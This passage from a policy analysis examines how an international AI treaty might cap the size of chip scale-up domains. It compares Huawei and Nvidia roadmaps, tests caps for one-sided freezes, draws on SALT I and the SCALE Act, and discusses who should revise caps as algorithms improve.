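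A treaty meant only to stop separate domains from training together can limit each domain's outside link directly, without rating the chips. It would still need a compute limit for training inside each domain.

Many governments would want a cap to serve several of these purposes at once. Separate limits on compute and memory would be safer than a weighted score, because an owner could not offset an excess in one by staying below the limit on the other. The memory limit should be well above the H100's 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. At 80 gigabytes, Huawei could link eight Ascend 950DTs for every four B300s. At about 155 gigabytes, it could link 17, and the United States would lead in compute by the same ratio as China would lead in memory.

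## Setting and revising the level of a cap

After agreeing on a unit, negotiators still have to agree on a number, and one that suits both sides now may hold one of them back a few years later. For example, a cap of 1,024 chips per domain would allow every system that Huawei and Nvidia now sell. By the end of 2028, it could cut Huawei's planned domains to a quarter of their intended size without affecting Nvidia's.

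### A test for a capability freeze

Three figures for each state show whether a cap would freeze it.

1. Headroom today is the capped level divided by what the state already fields. Below 1, the state has to break up existing systems.
2. The growth share is the part of the state's planned growth that comes through the capped quantity.
3. Later headroom is the capped level divided by what the state plans to field two chip generations from now.

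A cap freezes a state if the state's headroom is near or below 1 today and far below 1 later, and its growth share is large. The freeze is one-sided if the rival still has room to carry out its plans.

Chip count and chip performance multiply, so the growth share needs logarithms. If a company plans to multiply the number of chips by g<sub>n</sub> and the performance of each by g<sub>q</sub>, the share that comes through chip count is

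ln g<sub>n</sub> ÷ (ln g<sub>n</sub> + ln g<sub>q</sub>).

Huawei now sells domains of 1,024 Ascend 950s. The Ascend 970, two generations later, should be four times as fast. If it comes in domains of 4,096, like the Atlas 960E, each domain will also have four times as many chips, so chip count will account for half of the growth in a domain's speed, measured on a log scale. Nvidia plans to go from domains of 72 B300s to domains of 576 Rubin Ultras. That is eight times as many chips, each about 2.8 times as fast, so chip count accounts for about two thirds of the growth.

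| Cap per domain | Company | Headroom today | Growth share | Later headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 chips | Huawei | 0.07 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 72 chips | Nvidia | 1.0 | 67% | 0.13 |
| 1,024 chips | Huawei | 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1,024 chips | Nvidia | 14 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Huawei | 0.03 | 100% | 0.002 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Nvidia | 0.07 | 100% | 0.003 |
| 512 H100-equivalents | Huawei | 1.0 | 100% | 0.06 |
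| 512 H100-equivalents | Nvidia | 2.1 | 100% | 0.09 |

Of the four caps, only the limit of 1,024 chips would constrain just one company, Huawei. Better chips could still make Huawei's domains four times as powerful, rather than the planned 16 times, while Nvidia could carry out its whole plan. Drafters could choose this number without meaning to target Huawei, because it is round and is the largest domain that the UALink standard allows.

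The result changes if the test covers the whole American fleet. Google's TPU 8t domains have 9,600 chips, so a cap of 1,024 gives Google a headroom of 0.11. That cap would be one-sided between Huawei and Nvidia but not between China and the United States.

The test relies on companies' plans, which are easy to inflate. Huawei announced an Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips but sells one with 1,024. If negotiators assumed that the Ascend 970 would come in domains of 15,488 chips, the size Huawei announced for the Atlas 960, Huawei's later headroom under the 1,024-chip cap would fall from 0.25 to 0.07, and its case for a higher cap would look much stronger. Figures for chips ordered and systems delivered would be a safer basis for the test than announced plans.

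### Two generations under a fixed cap

Under a fixed count cap, both companies can still improve the chips. The table shows the peak performance of a 72-chip domain in H100-equivalents.

| Chips compared | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 and B300 | 36 | 245 | 6.8 times |
| Ascend 960 and Rubin | 72 | 637 | 8.8 times |
| Ascend 970 and Rubin Ultra | 144 | 691 | 4.8 times |

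Over the two generations, Nvidia's domain gains 446 H100-equivalents and Huawei's gains 108. The absolute gap more than doubles, but the ratio of Nvidia's domain to Huawei's falls because Huawei's grows faster in proportion.

That last row is uncertain. It uses Epoch AI's median estimate for Rubin Ultra, which makes the chip only slightly faster than Rubin. Epoch AI thinks it could be up to twice as fast as Rubin, which would keep Nvidia's lead at nearly nine times. The Ascend 970 is also not due until the end of 2028, when Nvidia may already be shipping Feynman, its first generation with stacked logic. A count cap would therefore leave Huawei well behind per domain, but Huawei might not keep falling further behind.

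A fixed compute cap allows fewer chips to be linked as each chip becomes more powerful. Under a cap of 16 H100-equivalents, Huawei's allowance would fall from 31 Ascend 950s to 15 Ascend 960s and then seven Ascend 970s. Nvidia's would fall from four B300s to a single Rubin, which could not be linked to any other chip.

This cap freezes the peak performance of a domain at the same level for both countries. They could still improve the memory, links and software, and build more domains.

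### Open freezes and one-sided freezes

Some proposals are explicitly meant as a freeze. Scher and colleagues propose a halt on progress towards superintelligence that they say could last decades. They would limit each training run to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is less than companies in both countries have already used. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

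They argue that the halt has to cover both countries because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also say the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and lose the American technological lead.

The case for a one-sided freeze depends on the value of that lead. David Feith (2026), a former US official, told a Senate committee that compute is likely to decide the competition and that the United States and its allies have a substantial advantage in it. For someone who thinks the world is safer with America ahead, a cap that limits Huawei's domains while Nvidia's chips improve would serve much the same purpose as export controls.

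But a treaty, unlike export controls, needs China's consent. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Drafters could hardly hide such an effect from Chinese negotiators, since both companies publish their roadmaps and the test above needs little more. If China discovered the effect only after signing, it would have good reason to leave the treaty and distrust its inspectors.

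A different objection to an open freeze is that equal ceilings preserve the leader's advantage in total compute. With domains capped at 16 H100-equivalents each, Nvidia's 2026 output would fill about 1.4 million domains and Huawei's about 55,000, the same 26 to 1 ratio as without the cap. Nvidia sells to many countries, but Americans hold most of the chips that China would be competing against.

A defender of equal ceilings can answer that the cap did not create this ratio. If the treaty also limits the links between domains, the country with more of them cannot combine them into one larger training run. This is a good answer for training but a weaker one for other work, because a country with 26 times as many domains can serve far more users and run far more small experiments at once. Only a limit on each country's total compute would change that, and the United States would give up more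 under such a limit than under any cap discussed so far.

### What each side has said

None of the American or Chinese statements cited here specifically addresses the size of scale-up domains, but the two sides' positions on hardware in general differ widely.

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for slower progress at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

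China's Foreign Ministry responded within two days, calling the warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the American debate as an argument over how best to contain China. In their view, those who want to slow down and those who refuse a moratorium both aim to keep the United States ahead.

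Some American officials have come close to confirming this. Qi cites House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said the United States cannot have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said it must stay ahead.

In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei opposes a pause in AI development and welcomes a modest step the two governments have taken together, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

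Chinese experts have rejected limits on development too. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back.

An American offer that combined equal caps with continued export controls would therefore look to China like two restrictions. The controls keep Huawei's chips weak, and a count cap would stop Huawei from compensating by using more of them. A compute cap would let Huawei use more chips, but China could still object that it would be giving up growth while remaining cut off from better chips and machines.

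### Equal and unequal ceilings

An equal ceiling is the easiest to explain to a parliament, but which country gains depends on whether the ceiling is set in chips or compute. An equal number of chips favours the country with stronger chips, while equal compute favours the country that can afford more domains. Each side can also try to shape the rules for rating chips in its own favour.

A treaty could set unequal ceilings, allowing China more chips to make up for their being weaker. It might allow the United States 72 chips per domain and China 486, enough to match 72 B300s today. But one generation later, the American domain would lead by 637 H100-equivalents to 486. A generation after that, the Chinese domain would lead by 972 to 691 if Rubin Ultra's improvement is as modest as Epoch AI's median estimate.

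The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with missiles. In 1972, in the first round of their talks on strategic arms (SALT I), they signed an Interim Agreement that stopped both from adding missile launchers for five years. The combined ceilings on land and submarine launchers were about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

The Nixon administration defended the lower American limit on launchers by pointing out that the agreement did not cover long-range bombers, of which the United States had more, or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun to fit missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, which the Soviet Union had not yet deployed. The United States therefore had more warheads despite having fewer launchers.

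Senator Henry Jackson thought this advantage would be temporary. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry heavier payloads. Once Soviet engineers had mastered multiple warheads, the bigger missiles could carry more of them, and the Soviet Union would also be allowed more launchers. Congress approved the agreement with an amendment by Jackson that urged the president not to accept a future treaty that set lower levels for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

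The Soviet Union deployed multiple warheads in the mid-1970s. It also deployed the SS-19, a new missile with a much larger payload, in places the agreement had allowed for lighter ones. In 1974 the two governments agreed to cap each side at 2,400 missile launchers and bombers combined, of which at most 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. They did not limit total throw-weight until the START treaty of 1991.

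In an AI treaty, chips would correspond to launchers and chip performance to payload. China would have the higher count, while the United States would have the better technology. If China accepted a ceiling of 486 chips and then doubled the performance of each chip twice, American critics could repeat Jackson's argument almost word for word.

An expiry date can limit the damage. SALT I's missile limits expired after five years, which forced both sides to revisit them. AI chips change faster than missiles did, so unequal limits on chip numbers would need to expire with each chip generation, or about once a year on Huawei's schedule. Expiry is less urgent for a limit on compute, which accounts for the chips' performance as well as their number.

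Unequal caps give each state a reason to look weak during negotiations. Either side could delay releasing a new chip until after signing the agreement, or rate a partly disabled version and sell the full version later.

### Exempting existing systems

A treaty could exempt existing domains and apply the cap only to new ones. This would avoid the cost of breaking up working systems, which matters most to Huawei under a low cap on the number of chips. If a 72-chip cap exempted the thousand or so CloudMatrix384s already deployed, Huawei's customers could keep them intact.

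American companies could gain more from the same exemption, since ten of Google's TPU 8t superpods would match all those Huawei systems. The exemption favours whichever country has built the most by the cut-off date, and both countries would have a reason to build quickly before then.

Owners could also upgrade exempt systems under the guise of repairs. Replacing the 910Cs in an exempt system with Ascend 970s would raise its peak performance two and a half times without adding a chip. A treaty would therefore need to exempt particular systems with particular chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online version of the MIRI draft, points out that the Washington naval treaty of 1922 included a table naming the ships that each navy had to scrap. An AI treaty could similarly list exempt domains by location and chip serial numbers, and let each exemption end when the hardware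 wears out.

### Scheduled increases

If the parties agreed in advance to double the cap with each chip generation, Huawei could plan its designs around known limits. A compute cap that started at 512 H100-equivalents would rise to 1,024 and then 2,048. These increases match Huawei's planned doublings, so the company could keep selling domains of 1,024 chips.

Nvidia's 72-chip racks would also comply, but the 576-chip Rubin Ultra system would have 2.7 times the permitted compute. The schedule would therefore hold back any company that planned to increase the compute of its systems faster than the schedule allowed. On present plans that includes Huawei, since 4,096 Ascend 970s would have four times the permitted compute.

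A published schedule leaves little to manipulate once the treaty is in force. Most of the manoeuvring would come earlier, when each side had an interest in exaggerating or denying its plans. The greater danger is that the cap rises even if the reasons for raising it no longer hold. If Huawei's next chip is late, the higher cap no longer restricts Huawei, and the extra room goes to the United States. The cap also rises on schedule even if models turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

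### Indexing to the weaker side's best chip

A cap could rise when the weaker side's chips improve, rather than on a fixed schedule. An American export-control bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), known as the SCALE Act, already indexes its limit this way. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, introduced it in April 2026. The idea goes back to his August 2025 letter asking the Commerce Department to tie the limit to what China can produce rather than to how far a chip falls short of America's best (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

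The bill limits the chips American companies may sell to China, so it is not a cap on domains.

1. The Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence measure China's chips by processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory.
2. They find the best chip that China makes in sustained mass production. China must make enough of it to meet at least 25% of annual demand for AI hardware in China and the other countries the bill covers.
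3. The department refuses licences for chips above 110% of that chip's performance. It may set the limit lower, but not higher.
4. It repeats the exercise at least once a year. It may not lower the limit from one period to the next unless it tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires this.

If the Ascend 950 qualified, its TPP of 8,000 would put the limit at 8,800. That is a little over half the TPP of an H100. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. Current policy is looser. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the Commerce Department decided in January 2026 to review H200 sales to China case by case and to cap shipments at half of each chip's American sales.

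The production test is the easiest part of the index to manipulate. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 Ascend 950PRs will be produced in 2026. That chip would qualify if officials estimated annual demand at 3 million chips, but not at 4 million. The 950DT, at 320,000, would qualify only if they estimated demand below 1.3 million. If no chip qualifies, the bill requires the department to refuse all sales, so a high estimate of demand could block every sale.

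The limit also depends on which version qualifies. A limit based on the 950PR would allow 1.76 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while one based on the 950DT would allow 4.4 TB/s. Chips that foreign factories made for Huawei do not count, which would exclude the many 910Cs with TSMC dies.

The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents the index as a way for American companies to compete in China without supplying anything China could not roughly match. The bill's policy statement adds two further aims, which are for American products to crowd out Chinese ones in China and for no adversary to approach parity in total AI hardware. To prevent parity, the department would normally refuse a sale that took the adversaries' combined hardware above 5% of the American total. China could then buy chips slightly better than its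 own, but it could not use such purchases to catch up in total compute.

A treaty could use the same index for a fairer purpose. For example, it could cap every domain in both countries at 110% of the compute of 1,024 of China's best mass-produced chips.

| Best Chinese chip | Cap (H100-equivalents) | Ascends allowed | Nvidia chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 563 | 1,126 | 166 B300s |
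| Ascend 960 | 1,126 | 1,126 | 128 Rubins |
| Ascend 970 | 2,253 | 1,126 | 237 Rubin Ultras |

The cap would never force Huawei to sell smaller systems than it does today, and the two countries would always have about the same compute per domain. Nvidia could keep building 72-chip racks but could not sell its 576-chip system. China would gain most, because the limit on American systems would rise only when Chinese chips improved.

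That gives each government odd incentives. China could keep the American cap low by delaying mass production of a new chip or spreading production over several models, though its own domains would then stop growing too. American export controls, by slowing Chinese chips, would also lower the cap on American domains. American companies might then lobby for looser controls, which Congress would probably not welcome, though China would.

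### Why a fixed level goes out of date

The methods described so far adjust a cap for changes in hardware, but software changes too. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a hardware limit that was safe when the parties signed allows more capable models every year.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

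According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can miss powerful models. Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold may affect it more than most.

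In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The user feared that computers too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more.

The disclosure matters for a cap on domains because single domains are approaching that scale. At 8-bit precision and 40% of peak, an isolated domain of 576 Rubin Ultras would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine months, and a full Atlas 960E would in about a year. Either could complete a training run as large as those behind most of the 2026 Claude models without connecting to anything outside the domain.

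Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts many tests on one scale and finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a year from now, a domain of 16 H100-equivalents could reach a capability that takes 96 today.

To cancel this out, the cap would have to fall to 2.7 H100-equivalents after one year and 0.44 after two. After one year, a single B300 would exceed the cap, but an owner could still link five Ascend 950s. After two years, a single Ascend 950 would exceed it too. A falling cap therefore excludes the strongest chips first, and soon becomes a limit on individual chips instead of on linking them.

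The rate may be higher for developers who are following others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly improvement of 16 to 60 times, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. This measure suits a cap meant to stop someone from reproducing a known dangerous model on permitted hardware. But some of the improvement may come from learning from the outputs of stronger models, and a treaty that stopped developers from building those models would slow it.

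Compute limits could also slow algorithmic progress directly, since researchers need compute to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this link in a model where slower compute growth slows capability growth. A cap on domain size would do little to slow algorithmic progress this way, because it doesn't limit total compute and many experiments fit in a small domain. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

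### Who decides on a revision

Setting the cap by a schedule or indexing it to Chinese chips would not account for algorithmic progress, so someone has to review the level. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly and can act quickly. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a full vote in parliament.

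They also suggest how to choose the new number. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

A state could manipulate this review by keeping an efficient model secret or overstating the compute it used. AI companies usually treat these figures as trade secrets, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure hurt the company competitively. The panel would need access to training records in both countries, and each side would worry about what the other's experts might learn from them.

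OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits on themselves using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. This might seem an easier test, but Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A panel that relied on pretraining loss would therefore miss some of the progress it was meant to track.

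The MIRI draft gives a new international agency the power to make revisions. The agency's director-general could immediately change the size at which a cluster needs monitoring if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approved it. If the council did not reach consensus within 24 hours, it would decide by a majority of the members present and voting. A cap on domains could use the same procedure.

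Who gains depends on the council's composition. In the online draft, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the limit against the wishes of both the United States and China. Either government seems very unlikely to accept that for its most valuable industry. Both would at least try to influence the ten elected members and the choice of director-general.

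Scher and colleagues describe a smaller council, with the United States and China as its first members. With only those two, a majority would need both, so under the same voting rule either country could block a permanent change. Emergency changes would lapse after 30 days, and the old level would return. This protects each country from being outvoted, but it favours whichever country benefits from the existing level. If a 1,024-chip cap came to restrict Huawei but not Nvidia, the United States could keep it in place by voting no.

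The parties could reduce this advantage by agreeing in advance on what happens when they disagree. If a count cap expired after each chip generation, the United States would have to negotiate to keep it. But a state could then end all limits by refusing to renew them. An indexed compute cap is a safer fallback, because it would keep adjusting for changes in hardware while the two governments argued. It would not adjust for better algorithms, so the director-general would still need the power to lower it in an emergency.
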